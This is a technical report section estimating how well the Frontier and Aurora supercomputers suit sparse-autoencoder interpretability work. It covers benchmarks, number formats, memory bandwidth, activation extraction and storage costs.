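Going from FP64 to BF16 also cuts the bytes per number to a quarter, which raises the intensity of a matrix product fourfold and helps offset the higher balance. On Frontier's matrix cores the balance rises fourfold too, so the smallest square product that can reach peak speed has about 360 rows in either format. On Aurora the balance rises nearly fifteenfold, so the smallest such product grows from about 180 rows to about 660 (all derived).

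Some of the difference between the two machines comes from comparing Frontier's nominal memory bandwidth with Aurora's measured bandwidth. OLCF (2023) reports measured bandwidth on Frontier at 77% to 90% of peak, which would raise its BF16 balance to between 133 and 155 (derived). An ALCF presentation gives Aurora's nominal GPU memory bandwidth as 208.9 petabytes per second, or 19.7 terabytes per second per node. That is over 60% more than ALCF measured and would lower Aurora's balance to 134 (both derived).

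### What the three benchmarks measure

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by their score on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that solves a dense system of N linear equations in FP64. The score is the number of operations, about ⅔ × N³, divided by the time taken.

Nearly all of those operations are matrix multiplication. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid et al., 2026) reports that Aurora's run processed the matrix in blocks 384 columns wide. Each update of a matrix entry therefore takes 768 FLOP and moves 16 bytes, an intensity of 48 FLOP per byte (derived). This is about three times Aurora's FP64 balance, so HPL hardly tests memory bandwidth.

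HPL-MxP solves the same kind of problem as HPL but does most of the arithmetic in lower precision. It first factorizes the matrix in a 16-bit format, which gives a rough solution. It then computes the remaining error in FP64, uses the factors to estimate a correction, and repeats until the answer is as accurate as HPL's. Goto and colleagues say that Aurora's version stores the matrix in BF16, while Allen and colleagues say it uses FP16. Aurora's GPUs multiply matrices equally fast in both formats.

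The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) benchmark solves a sparse system of linear equations, in which nearly all the matrix entries are zero. Many physical simulations have this form because each point in space interacts directly only with its neighbors. HPCG repeatedly reads the nonzero entries. Each entry typically takes 8 bytes for its value and 4 for its position, and the processor uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is 0.17 FLOP per byte (derived), so memory bandwidth determines the score.

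| Benchmark | Arithmetic | Frontier | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL | FP64, dense | 1,353 PFLOP/s | 1,012 PFLOP/s |
| HPL-MxP | Mostly 16-bit, dense | 11,400 PFLOP/s | 11,640 PFLOP/s |
| HPCG | FP64, sparse | 14.05 PFLOP/s | 5.61 PFLOP/s |

The HPL scores come from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) and the HPCG scores from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). Frontier and Aurora were still third and fourth on HPL in November 2026, and their HPL-MxP scores had not changed, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian press report.

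Frontier's HPCG score is about 1% of its HPL score, almost entirely because HPCG reuses each number it fetches from memory far less often. Aurora's HPCG score is much lower than Frontier's, but Allen and colleagues note that Aurora's run used only 4,096 nodes. That works out to 1.4 TFLOP/s per node, compared with 1.4 to 1.5 for Frontier if its run used at least 9,400 nodes (both figures derived). The roofline model predicts similar per-node scores because the two machines' nodes have nearly equal memory bandwidth.

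### Reading the scores per node

The TOP500 list also gives each machine's theoretical peak, 2,056 PFLOP/s for Frontier and 1,980 for Aurora. Dividing each machine's HPL score by its peak suggests that Frontier reached 66% of peak and Aurora 51% (derived), though both percentages can be somewhat misleading.

Frontier's listed core count corresponds to 9,604 nodes, and its listed peak to 214 TFLOP/s per node (both derived). That matches four accelerators at 53 TFLOP/s each plus 2 TFLOP/s for the central processor. So for the accelerators, the peak counts only the vector units, although the matrix cores are twice as fast at FP64. Frontier's HPL run achieved 141 TFLOP/s per node, or 37% of the matrix peak (derived).

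Aurora's listed core count corresponds to all 10,624 nodes (derived), but the run used 9,234. It achieved 110 TFLOP/s per node, or 61% of the rate ALCF measured for FP64 matrix multiplication (derived).

HPL-MxP is the closest of the three benchmarks to dense autoencoder training, since both consist mainly of large 16-bit matrix products. In Aurora's run, each update of a matrix entry had an intensity of about 768 FLOP per byte, over three times the node's BF16 balance (derived). The run used 9,500 nodes and achieved 1,225 TFLOP/s per node, 46% of the measured BF16 rate. Frontier achieved about 1,190 TFLOP/s per node, or 77% of its nominal peak, if it used as many nodes as it did for HPL (all derived).

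Aurora's large advantage in BF16 therefore almost disappears over the whole benchmark. Such a score depends only partly on the GPUs. Goto and colleagues describe work that Aurora's central processors do between the large matrix products, and some of it gets slower as the blocks get bigger. Autoencoder training has no equivalent of that work, so HPL-MxP may underrate Aurora for this purpose.

Aurora's HPL run used 1.6 × 10²² FLOP in 4.4 hours, the same amount of compute as the middle estimate for OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder with ideal sparse kernels. The HPL-MxP run used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP in just over three hours, about twice the reported compute budget of the first Gemma Scope (all derived).

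Scientific programs on Aurora show a similar gap between formats. *Precision vs. Flop/s Performance* compares three finalists for the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, an award for supercomputer applications. A quantum physics program in FP64 sustained 0.71 EFLOP/s on 9,600 nodes. Another, mixing FP64 with FP32 and BF16, sustained 1.87 EFLOP/s. AERIS, an AI model of the Earth's weather and climate that uses only FP32 and BF16, sustained 10.2 EFLOP/s on 10,080 nodes, nearly 14 times the FP64 program's rate per node (derived).

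### How much faster 16-bit arithmetic is on other chips

A chip's ratio of BF16 to FP64 speed gives some idea of which work its designers favored. The table lists matrix multiplication speeds in both formats and the ratios calculated from them. The speeds for Aurora's GPU are measured, and the others are nominal. The table excludes the higher BF16 speeds Nvidia quotes, which apply only when half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern.

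| Accelerator | FP64 (TFLOP/s) | BF16 (TFLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X (Frontier) | 95.7 | 383 | 4 |
| Intel Max 1550 (Aurora) | 29.2 | about 420 | 14 |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | about 990 | 15 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 40 | about 2,250 | about 56 |

The MI250X stands out for its low ratio of BF16 to FP64 peak. Its FP64 matrix peak is higher than that of the H100, which came out a year later, but its BF16 peak is only 39% of the H100's (derived). Even if we use the MI250X's slower vector units for FP64, the ratio is only 8. Aurora's GPU has almost the same ratio as the H100, which companies bought in huge numbers to train language models, but it is slower than the H100 in both formats.

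Nvidia has since reduced FP64 throughput further. The B300, a later version of the B200, delivers little more than 1 TFLOP/s at that precision, so the ratio is well over 1,000.

Whole-machine scores follow the same order. TOP500 (2026) gives HPL-MxP scores as multiples of HPL scores, and the multiple is 8.4 for Frontier and 11.5 for Aurora. The highest on the list is 24.4, for CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from B200s. Newer public machines are also moving in this direction. Germany's JUPITER Booster, for example, uses Nvidia's GH200, whose GPU is from the same generation as the H100.

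### Were the machines designed around FP64 benchmarks?

People sometimes describe exascale supercomputers as designed around FP64 benchmarks, and this is partly true, especially of Frontier. In ORNL's *The Journey to Frontier*, Scott Atchley of Oak Ridge calls the exascale number "one of those magic thresholds", and HPL is the benchmark used to show that a machine has crossed it. Smith and James say that AMD enhanced the MI250X's matrix cores with an emphasis on high-performance computing. Compared with the previous chip, matrix speed rose by a factor of 8.3 in FP64, 4.2 in BF16 and only 2.1 in FP16. They also present a separate "flagship" node design for machine learning, with eight accelerators of a sister model, the MI250, but Frontier uses the design they label for high-performance computing.

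But much of what the designers measured was application speed. According to OLCF, the program that prepared scientific software for Frontier judged success by how much better each application ran on Frontier than on Summit, Oak Ridge's previous large machine. The architecture paper *Frontier* traces the Department of Energy's strategy to a 2008 report from the defense research agency DARPA, which listed power, memory, concurrency and resiliency as the main challenges.

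Aurora fits the description less well. Intel's GPU does its FP64 arithmetic on the vector units and reserves the matrix units for lower precision. Allen and colleagues explain that this design benefits a broader range of scientific applications. A company that cared mainly about HPL would have put FP64 in the matrix units, since HPL is nearly all matrix multiplication. AMD's matrix cores do support FP64.

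Argonne also tested Aurora with eleven reference applications, aiming for at least 50 times the performance of a 20-petaflop machine. Four were machine-learning programs, including the language model BERT, and three were for data analysis. Nine met the target. Nekbone, a fluid dynamics program, was one of the two that missed it, because GPU memory bandwidth limited it to 22 times the 20-petaflop machine's performance.

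Both centers now list AI among their machines' purposes. Allen and colleagues write that Intel designed Aurora's GPU from the outset for an expected convergence of AI and scientific computing. OLCF's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing* describes Frontier as designed for modeling, simulation and AI. Both accounts date from after the machines were running, when AI had become a much stronger selling point, so the hardware is better evidence of the original priorities. The hardware suggests that AMD built Frontier's accelerator mainly for 64-bit scientific computing, while Intel tried to make Aurora's suit both scientific computing and AI.

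## Is activation extraction limited by memory bandwidth?

Memory bandwidth usually doesn't limit activation extraction, because most autoencoder studies only need the language model to read existing text. It does limit a model that is generating new text. For small models, the harder problem is often moving the activations off the GPUs and onto disk.

### Reading existing text

A model that reads a passage processes all of its tokens together. The GPU loads each weight from memory once and uses it for every token in the batch. A BF16 weight takes up 2 bytes and accounts for two FLOP per token, so for a batch of B tokens

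arithmetic intensity ≈ 2B ÷ 2 = B FLOP per byte.

Frontier's MI250X has a machine balance of about 120 FLOP per byte in BF16, so above roughly 120 tokens, arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth limits its speed. The threshold for an Aurora node is about 220 tokens. Nvidia's chips are similar to Aurora's, with a balance of about 214 for one version of the H100, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026). Reading each product's inputs and writing its outputs also uses bandwidth, but for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix this raises the MI250X's threshold only to about 127 tokens (derived). A single passage of 1,024 tokens, the length DeepMind used, is well above all these thresholds.

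One way to test whether memory is the limit is to lower the processor's clock speed without slowing the memory. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports this test on Nvidia's H200. Lowering the clock speed slowed matrix products while the model processed input text, but matrix products during generation were limited by memory at any clock speed. Processing input also drew so much power that the chip automatically lowered its clock speed to between 1.5 and 1.6 GHz during matrix products, compared with about 1.83 GHz during generation.

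The same measurements show an exception in some newer models that replace part of their attention with recurrent layers, which update a running summary of the text. Memory bandwidth limited those layers even during reading, but matrix products still took 57% to 75% of the GPU's time.

### Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of the experts, so the tokens in a batch share fewer of the weights. *The qs Inequality* (2026) gives the average number of tokens that reach each expert as

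tokens per expert = B × (active experts ÷ total experts).

Kimi K2 Thinking uses eight of the 384 experts in a layer for each token, so a batch must have 48 times as many tokens as an average expert receives. For an average expert to receive 120 tokens on Frontier, the batch needs about 5,800. Aurora needs a batch of about 10,600, or about 220 tokens per expert (all derived). Counting the experts' inputs and outputs as well raises Frontier's batch size to about 6,200 tokens (derived, for experts with an inner width of 2,048).

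A batch of a few hundred tokens makes the GPUs load nearly all of the trillion weights, because different tokens are routed to different experts, but each expert processes only a handful of tokens. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the chance that no token in a batch is routed to a particular expert as (1 − 1/s)ᴮ, where B is the number of tokens in the batch and s is the ratio of total to active experts. This assumes that tokens are routed independently and evenly. With s = 48, the chance is 12% for 100 tokens and 0.5% for 256 (derived).

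Real routing is uneven, so some experts need an even larger batch. *Sieve* (2026) found that memory still limited more than half of the experts in two newer models at a batch size of 256. This is the best argument for the common view. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that models are activating a shrinking share of their weights, which is pushing even reading text toward the memory limit.

Extraction can avoid the memory bandwidth limit by using large batches because, unlike a chat service, it has all its text in advance and no users waiting for a reply. On Frontier, a batch of six 1,024-token passages is enough for an average expert to avoid the limit, and doubling or quadrupling the batch helps experts that receive fewer tokens.

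Memory bandwidth probably doesn't explain the low utilization (about 11%) of the Kimi K2 Thinking run either. Goodfire describes reading text as limited by compute. The GPUs it probably used can read their entire memory in about 30 milliseconds, and one of its nodes processed about 400 tokens in that time (derived). Loading weights could have taken up the whole run only if batches were as small as about 400 tokens, but inference servers normally read text in batches of thousands of tokens.

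The network could be a more serious limit on Frontier. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes in BF16, so it needs at least four or five nodes. If those nodes divide up the experts, every token has to travel to its experts and back. Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) estimate in *LatentMoE* that this exchange takes about nine times as long as the arithmetic for a Qwen3 model on Nvidia's GB200. They count only one of the three weight matrices in each expert, and counting all three would lower the ratio to about three (derived). For a Kimi-sized model on Frontier, the exchange could take up to five times as long as the experts' arithmetic at peak speed (derived, for 16-bit numbers).

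A team can avoid most of this traffic by giving each node a block of consecutive layers, with all of their experts. Then only the residual stream has to pass between nodes, at 14 kilobytes per token (derived). *ExaServe* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) splits Llama 3.1 405B this way across pairs of Aurora nodes.

### Generating text

When a model generates text, it can't compute each token until it has the one before it. Each step therefore loads the weights to produce just one token per passage, so the arithmetic intensity is at best the number of passages the GPU is processing at once.

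The weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model take up 16 gigabytes. One of the eight GPUs in a Frontier node can read them 100 times a second at 1.6 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most 100 tokens a second when working on a single passage. At peak arithmetic speed, it could process existing text at about 12,000 tokens a second. Both token rates are derived.

Working on 120 passages at once doesn't close the gap, because each passage adds its own cache to read at every step. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that attention therefore stays limited by memory bandwidth during generation, whatever the batch size. In the Llama example, the caches for 120 passages of 2,000 tokens take up 31 gigabytes, twice as much as the weights. Reading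 the caches and weights takes 30 milliseconds per step, which limits the GPU to about 4,000 tokens a second, a third of its arithmetic limit (derived).

The gap between reading and generation is even wider for large mixture-of-experts models. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyzed a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 with 64 passages of 8,192 tokens each in progress. The arithmetic intensity was about 1,000 FLOP per byte for reading and about 11 for generation.

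Measurements on supercomputers are scarce, and most don't separate reading from generation. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) tested nodes built around the MT-3000 processor. Giving the program more memory bandwidth made it 2 to 2.25 times as fast, which was nearly proportional to the increase in bandwidth. The paper attributes the gain to faster cache access during generation.

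The most relevant figures for Aurora come from Wang and colleagues, who ran 12 copies of Llama 3 8B on each node and sent short requests, with about 75 input tokens and 64 output tokens. A node handled at most 118 requests a second, reading 8,800 tokens and generating 7,600. That is about 10% of the node's measured BF16 speed (derived). We would expect a low figure if generation limited the node's throughput, but the overhead of handling so many short requests could also contribute.

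Throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes, reaching 3.8 million tokens a second on 256 nodes. Starting the service on 256 nodes took about 30 minutes, or 128 node-hours (derived), mostly because the controlling software's work grew with the square of the number of nodes. An extraction job can avoid this by running an independent copy of the model on each node or small group of nodes.

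There seem to be no published measurements of the two phases on AMD's MI250X. *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024) tested the closely related MI250 with default settings and found that throughput fell once batches grew beyond a certain size. The software may have improved since then, but a team on Frontier should measure the best batch size before relying on the roofline model.

### When a study needs generated text

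Researchers can study a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, by running it on ordinary documents. Lieberum and colleagues used text like the model family's pretraining data to train all the Gemma Scope autoencoders except those for the chat-tuned model. With chat and reasoning models, researchers mostly want to know what happens inside the model as it answers a question or works through a problem. Web pages contain few examples of this, so the model has to generate the text itself.

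The model only has to generate the text once, as in Goodfire's run. Reading the text back in a separate pass repeats arithmetic the model already did while generating it, but reading is so much faster that this adds little compute time. At the rate Wang and colleagues measured, generating 10 billion tokens with Llama 3 8B would take about 370 Aurora node-hours, and reading them back at 30% utilization would take 56 (both derived). A token of text takes up 2 bytes, while its activation takes up several kilobytes (Yeung 2026, *How Small Can We Go?*), so a team could generate the text on other machines and bring only the transcripts to Frontier.

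### Moving the activations out

The amount of data that extraction produces depends on the shape of the model. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² weights, where d is the width of the residual stream, so each token takes 24d² FLOP per layer. Saving the residual stream after that layer in a 16-bit format takes 2d bytes. Dividing one by the other gives

data saved = 2d ÷ 24d² = 1 ÷ 12d bytes per FLOP.

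The number of layers cancels out of the ratio of activation data to computation, and the width ends up in the denominator, so narrower models produce more data for the same amount of computing. A Frontier node at 30% utilization does 460 TFLOP/s. At that rate, saving every layer's activations would produce about 50 gigabytes per second for a model with GPT-2 small's width of 768, and about 3 gigabytes per second at GPT-3's width of 12,288 (both derived).

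The table applies the same reasoning to two real models, using their parameter counts. All its figures are derived and are for one Frontier node at 30% utilization.

| What the team saves | Data per token | Data per second |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, all layers, three sites, 32-bit | 1.9 MB | 47 GB |
| Gemma 2 9B, all layers, three sites, 16-bit | 0.95 MB | 24 GB |
| Gemma 2 9B, one residual-stream site, 32-bit | 14 KB | 0.36 GB |
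| Kimi K2 Thinking, all 61 layers, 16-bit | 0.87 MB | 6.3 GB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, one layer, 16-bit | 14 KB | 0.1 GB |

The first row, DeepMind's plan for Gemma Scope, produces over 400 times as much data per second as the last row, which is like Goodfire's run. According to OLCF's hardware figures, the links from a node's eight GPUs to its central processor can carry 36 gigabytes per second each, or 288 in total, and the node's network connection can carry 100. Both are fast enough for the first row's 47 gigabytes per second, but OLCF lists the peak write speed of the node's local drives as only 2. A node that wrote everything to them would spend about 96% of its time waiting for the drives (derived). Even if the listed speed is for each of the two drives, they would be more than ten times too slow. A single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking needs only a twentieth of the listed speed.

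Activation extraction can also saturate shared storage quickly. At 30% of its measured speed, an Aurora node would produce about 81 gigabytes per second under DeepMind's plan (derived). Allen and colleagues give a peak of around 650 gigabytes per second for Flare, one of the two storage systems connected to Aurora, so eight nodes would saturate it (derived). DAOS, the faster system, could keep up with about 380 nodes (derived), which is under 4% of the machine, and only if no other project were using DAOS.

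### Reading the activations back

Every training run has to read the stored activations from disk again. DeepMind needed to read more than 1 gibibyte per second to train one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B, which is consistent with its published timing. A batch of 4,096 activations is 59 megabytes at 32-bit precision, and a 131,072-latent autoencoder processed a batch in 45 milliseconds, which works out to 1.2 gibibytes per second (derived).

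The required speed depends on the number of latents. Dense training takes 12 × d × M FLOP per activation, and a 32-bit activation takes up 4d bytes, so

data read = 4d ÷ 12dM = 1 ÷ 3M bytes per FLOP.

The required data rate does not depend on the activation width, and it falls as the dictionary grows because each activation takes more arithmetic to process. A Frontier node at 30% utilization would need 9.4 gigabytes per second for 16,384 latents, 1.2 for 131,072 and 0.15 for 1,048,576 (all derived). The local drives can read at 5.5 gigabytes per second, which is enough for any dictionary with more than about 28,000 latents, or about half that many with 16-bit activations (both derived).

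DeepMind's shared servers kept only recent batches in memory, and the training jobs using them ran at different speeds. A job that fell behind could miss some batches and read them on the server's next pass through the dataset. Different autoencoders therefore saw the data in different orders, but Lieberum and colleagues considered the gain in efficiency well worth it.

### Is it cheaper to store activations or regenerate them?

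Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storage is at least ten times cheaper and expect this to hold in general, but they don't give the prices they used, and different prices can change the answer.

For example, 8 billion activations from one site in Gemma 2 9B take up 115 terabytes in 32-bit form. Storing them for a month costs about $2,300 at a monthly price of $20 per terabyte. Regenerating them takes 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 140 hours on an H100 at 30% utilization, which costs about $400 at $3 an hour (all derived, with illustrative prices). Regenerating is much cheaper at these prices, but a company that owns its disks may pay far less for storage, which could explain DeepMind's result.

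On Frontier, a team extracting activations will usually run out of disk space well before it runs out of node-hours. Regenerating the 115 terabytes of activations takes about 89 node-hours (derived), less than 1% of even a small award of 15,000, but storing them takes more than twice the default disk quota.

Regenerating activations for many autoencoders takes a lot of compute. Gemma Scope has over 2,000 autoencoders, and a separate pass through the model for each would take around 180,000 node-hours if they all needed 8 billion tokens from the 9B model (derived). Storing activations also let DeepMind vary the sparsity separately from other settings. *CLT-Forge* found that saving activations is worthwhile once a team has reused them enough times to offset the work of writing them to storage.

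### Storing less

A team may not need to store as many activations as it trains on. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of different activations, repeating them to make up the total. Their main experiment was 96 runs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured quality by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. It rose steeply with the number of different activations and then leveled off.

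In runs of 1.28 billion tokens, a dictionary of about 16,000 latents came within half a percentage point of the best result with only 20 million different activations, each used 64 times. A dictionary of about 128,000 latents needed 160 million, each used eight times. These sets take up 153 gibibytes and 1.19 tebibytes, so either would fit on the local drives of a single Frontier node.

Reusing activations also saves extraction compute. Koriagin and colleagues give the ratio of the cost with fresh activations to the cost with reuse as

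N(G + S) ÷ (UG + NS),

where N is the number of training tokens, U the number of different activations, and G and S the costs of extracting and training on one activation. With the formulas for extraction and dense training, reuse would cut the total arithmetic by a factor of about 16 for the smaller dictionary and 2.7 for the larger one (derived, running the whole language model). Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running times.

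The number of activations needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of latents. If that continued, a dictionary of a million latents would need about 1.3 billion activations, and storage for the 61-layer study of a Kimi-sized model would fall from 8.7 petabytes to about 1.1 petabytes (both derived). But this extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which covered models of up to 8 billion parameters.

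Rare concepts are a further reason for caution, because an autoencoder can't learn a concept that is missing from the stored data, however often the data is repeated. A concept that appears once in 50 million tokens has about a 67% chance of being absent from a set of 20 million tokens and a 4% chance of being absent from 160 million (derived, treating tokens as independent). Missing it would hardly change explained variance, but finding rare concepts is much of the reason to train a wide dictionary.

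The other way to save space is to use fewer bits per number. If the language model runs in BF16, saving its activations in BF16 rather than FP32 loses no information. Yeung tested stronger compression by retraining autoencoders on compressed copies of the same activations and counting how many of the original latents reappeared.

These counts are hard to interpret alone, because training is very sensitive to small changes. On GPT-2, changing one number in a million by the smallest possible amount caused 29.5% of the latents to be lost. Yeung therefore compared each format with the effect of changing the random seed, after which only 23% of the latents reappeared. With simple 4-bit storage, only 15.6% reappeared. Rescaling each coordinate of the activation before rounding raised this to 38% with the same number of bits.

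The simple method fails because a few coordinates are much larger than the others. With one scale for the whole activation, most of the 16 available levels are used to cover the range of those few coordinates. CLT-Forge uses a single scale for each layer, which may partly explain its 12.5% reconstruction error even with 8 bits. With rescaling, 4-bit storage would reduce the output of DeepMind's plan from 47 to about 6 gigabytes per second on a Frontier node (derived), which is still too fast for the local drives. Yeung used only small models and short training runs, so a team working on a large model should repeat the comparison before relying on 4-bit storage.

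### When to extract on the fly

A team can also send activations straight to the programs that train the autoencoders, without saving them to disk. This suits teams with small or slow disks, teams with a fixed list of autoencoders, and, as Koriagin and colleagues point out, teams whose type of text changes during training.

How much arithmetic extraction adds depends heavily on how many autoencoders share each pass through the model. For one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B, extraction takes 3.3 times as much arithmetic as dense training if the autoencoder has 131,072 latents, and 0.4 times as much if it has a million. If the team trains 131,072-latent autoencoders for all 126 places in the model at once, extraction adds only 2.5% to the arithmetic of training (all derived).

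On Frontier, one node extracting activations could supply about 40 nodes training those 126 autoencoders, if all the nodes ran at 30% utilization. The extracting node would send 47 GB/s, about half of what its network connection can carry, and each training node would receive about 1.2 GB/s (all derived). Autoencoders that have different sparsity settings but train on the same place in the model should share nodes where possible, so that the network carries each activation only once.

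The training programs would still need to shuffle the activations, since neighboring tokens tend to have similar ones. DeepMind shuffled within groups of about a million. A group that size takes up 14 gigabytes for one site, or about 1.9 terabytes for all 126 sites (both derived). Spread over 40 nodes, the 1.9 terabytes comes to under 50 gigabytes per node, which fits easily in a Frontier node's 512 gigabytes of main memory.

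## Does autoencoder training suit machines built for 64-bit arithmetic?

Frontier and Aurora should handle autoencoder training reasonably well, but their 64-bit hardware contributes almost nothing to it. Training needs fast 16-bit matrix multiplication and, with sparse kernels, high memory bandwidth. Matrix multiplication limits training in dense code, but in sparse code it does so only if the batches are large.

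### Dense training

In one training step, the program takes a batch of B activations, computes the six matrix products and updates every weight. The products take 12 × B × d × M FLOP. The autoencoder has 2 × d × M weights, and a GPU that computes in BF16 but stores the weights in FP32 moves about 38 bytes for each of them (derived):

- The optimizer reads the weight, its gradient and two running statistics, then writes back the weight and the statistics. That is seven 4-byte numbers, or 28 bytes.
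- The program also writes a BF16 copy of the weight, reads that copy twice and writes the gradient, which adds 10 bytes.

This gives

arithmetic intensity ≈ 12BdM ÷ (38 × 2dM) ≈ 0.16 × B FLOP per byte.

With DeepMind's batch of 4,096 tokens, training performs about 650 operations per byte of memory traffic. The GPU also has to write and reread the latents' scores and gradients, at about 20 bytes per latent per token, which lowers the figure to about 500 for an activation width of 3,584 (both derived). This is four times Frontier's BF16 balance of 120 and more than twice Aurora's 220. The batch could shrink to about 800 tokens on Frontier, or 1,550 on Aurora, before memory bandwidth became the limit (derived). The number of latents cancels out, so these results apply to dictionaries of any width.

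Real code moves more data than this. Gao et al. also kept a moving average of each weight, and both Gao et al. and Lieberum et al. rescaled the decoder's columns after every update. Even with twice the weight traffic, the intensity at 4,096 tokens would be about 280 (derived), above the balance of either machine.

### Sparse training

Sparse kernels compute only the encoder's forward product in full, which cuts the arithmetic to about 2 × B × d × M. They hardly reduce the weight traffic. The usual optimizer, Adam, changes its running statistics for every weight at every step, including the weights of latents that were inactive throughout the batch. The traffic is still about 35 bytes per weight, so

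arithmetic intensity ≈ 2BdM ÷ (35 × 2dM) ≈ 0.03 × B FLOP per byte.

The table gives fuller estimates for a width of 3,584, 2²⁰ latents and 64 active latents per token. They include the traffic for scores and for fetching and updating individual columns. All the figures are derived.

| Type of step | Batch of 4,096 | Batch of 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | about 500 FLOP per byte | about 1,900 |
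| Sparse | about 100 FLOP per byte | about 700 |

At a batch of 4,096 tokens, the sparse step falls just below Frontier's balance and to less than half of Aurora's. The batch would need to be about 4,900 tokens to reach Frontier's balance and 10,400 to reach Aurora's (derived). OpenAI's usual batch of 131,072 tokens is far above both.

The roofline model assumes that arithmetic and data movement overlap, but the optimizer mostly runs after the matrix products have finished, so their times must be added. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports language-model training on Frontier at up to 125 TFLOP/s in BF16 on one of a node's eight GPUs, or 1,000 TFLOP/s per node. At that speed, the dense products for the autoencoder in the table take 185 milliseconds for 4,096 tokens, and the optimizer adds 18. With sparse kernels, the encoder's product takes 31 milliseconds and the optimizer still takes 18. This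 is a sixfold cut in arithmetic, but the whole step is only about 4.2 times as fast. With 131,072 tokens, the optimizer takes only 2% of the sparse step, and the speedup rises to 5.9. These times and speedups are derived and leave out the time for the sparse products themselves.

An optimizer that updated only the latents active in each batch would move far less data. In a batch of 4,096 tokens with 64 active latents each, at most a quarter of the million latents are active (derived). Skipping the rest would change the algorithm slightly, because Adam normally keeps changing a weight for a while after its gradient drops to zero.

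The memory limit is clear at very small batch sizes. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) measured about 10.5 milliseconds per step using OpenAI's sparse kernels on an autoencoder with 65,536 latents and a batch of 64. At that pace, the encoder's product amounts to 1.8 TFLOP/s, under 1% of what a recent data-center GPU can do in BF16 (derived). Merging the loss calculation into the decoder's kernel saved only 5%.

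Sparse products are also inefficient because the GPU has to fetch columns from scattered places in memory and reuses them very little. *CLT-Forge* measured when sparse decoding becomes faster than dense decoding for cross-layer transcoders with an activation width of 2,048. The two broke even at about 20 active latents with 16,384 latents per layer, 50 with 32,768 and 100 with 65,536. So the sparse version has to skip more than 99.8% of the products before it saves any time (derived). OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary is far past that point, but a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 50 or 100 active would train faster with a dense decoder. The CLT-Forge software checks the number of active latents during training and switches to sparse decoding once it becomes faster.

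### Which number formats training tolerates

DeepMind used 32-bit precision for Gemma Scope, but the utilization it reported suggests that the multiplications ran in BF16. This fits *ST-MoE* (2022), a paper on training mixture-of-experts models, which says Google's TPUs multiply matrices in BF16 and add up the results in FP32.

Later autoencoder projects have reported using BF16. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) used it for all activations and computations when they trained 256 autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to about 128,000 latents each. They report no loss of accuracy, and cite Gemma Scope as evidence that BF16 and FP32 activations perform similarly. *Feature Hedging* (2025) used a mixed-precision method that is now common, loading the weights in FP32 and letting the software convert them to BF16 during training, with a batch size of 4,096 on a single H100.

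The stored weights need more precision than the products because each update is tiny. BF16 has only about 8 bits of precision, so adding an update to a weight can leave it unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that such updates are lost permanently if a program keeps its weights only in BF16, while an FP32 copy accumulates them until they are large enough to change the BF16 value. With Adam, the problem affects weights much larger than 256 times the learning rate.

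BF16 starts to lose updates when a weight reaches about 256 times the learning rate, which is 0.018 for DeepMind's rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵. Training keeps each decoder column at length 1, so with 3,584 entries per column a typical entry is about 0.017 (both figures are derived). Many autoencoder weights are therefore close to this size, and the larger ones exceed it. Keeping an FP32 copy of the weights uses more memory and bandwidth but doesn't slow the matrix products.

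The other 16-bit format, FP16, is a worse choice because it can't represent very small numbers. Gao and colleagues found that averaging over a large batch often makes gradients very small. They therefore set epsilon, a constant that Adam adds to its estimate of the gradient's size, to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. The smallest positive number in FP16 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, almost a hundred times as large. BF16 avoids this problem because it has essentially the same range as FP32.

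### What 32-bit arithmetic costs

A team might still want to multiply matrices in FP32, for example to rule out rounding as the cause of a strange result. The table gives matrix multiplication speeds in TFLOP/s. The MI250X figures are nominal peaks from Smith and James, the Intel figures are medians measured by Allen and colleagues, and the H100 figures are Nvidia's nominal peaks. The last column is derived.

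| Accelerator | FP32 | TF32 | BF16 | Slowdown from using FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X (Frontier) | 95.7 | Not listed | 383 | 4 times |
| Intel Max 1550 (Aurora) | 44.0 | 212.8 | about 420 | about 10 times |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | about 495 | about 990 | about 15 times |

Switching from BF16 to FP32 slows training least on Frontier. A Frontier node is faster than an Aurora node in FP32, at 383 TFLOP/s compared with 258, although it is much slower in BF16. On Aurora or an H100, a team that wants more precision than BF16 would do better with TF32 than FP32, since TF32 runs at about half the BF16 speed.

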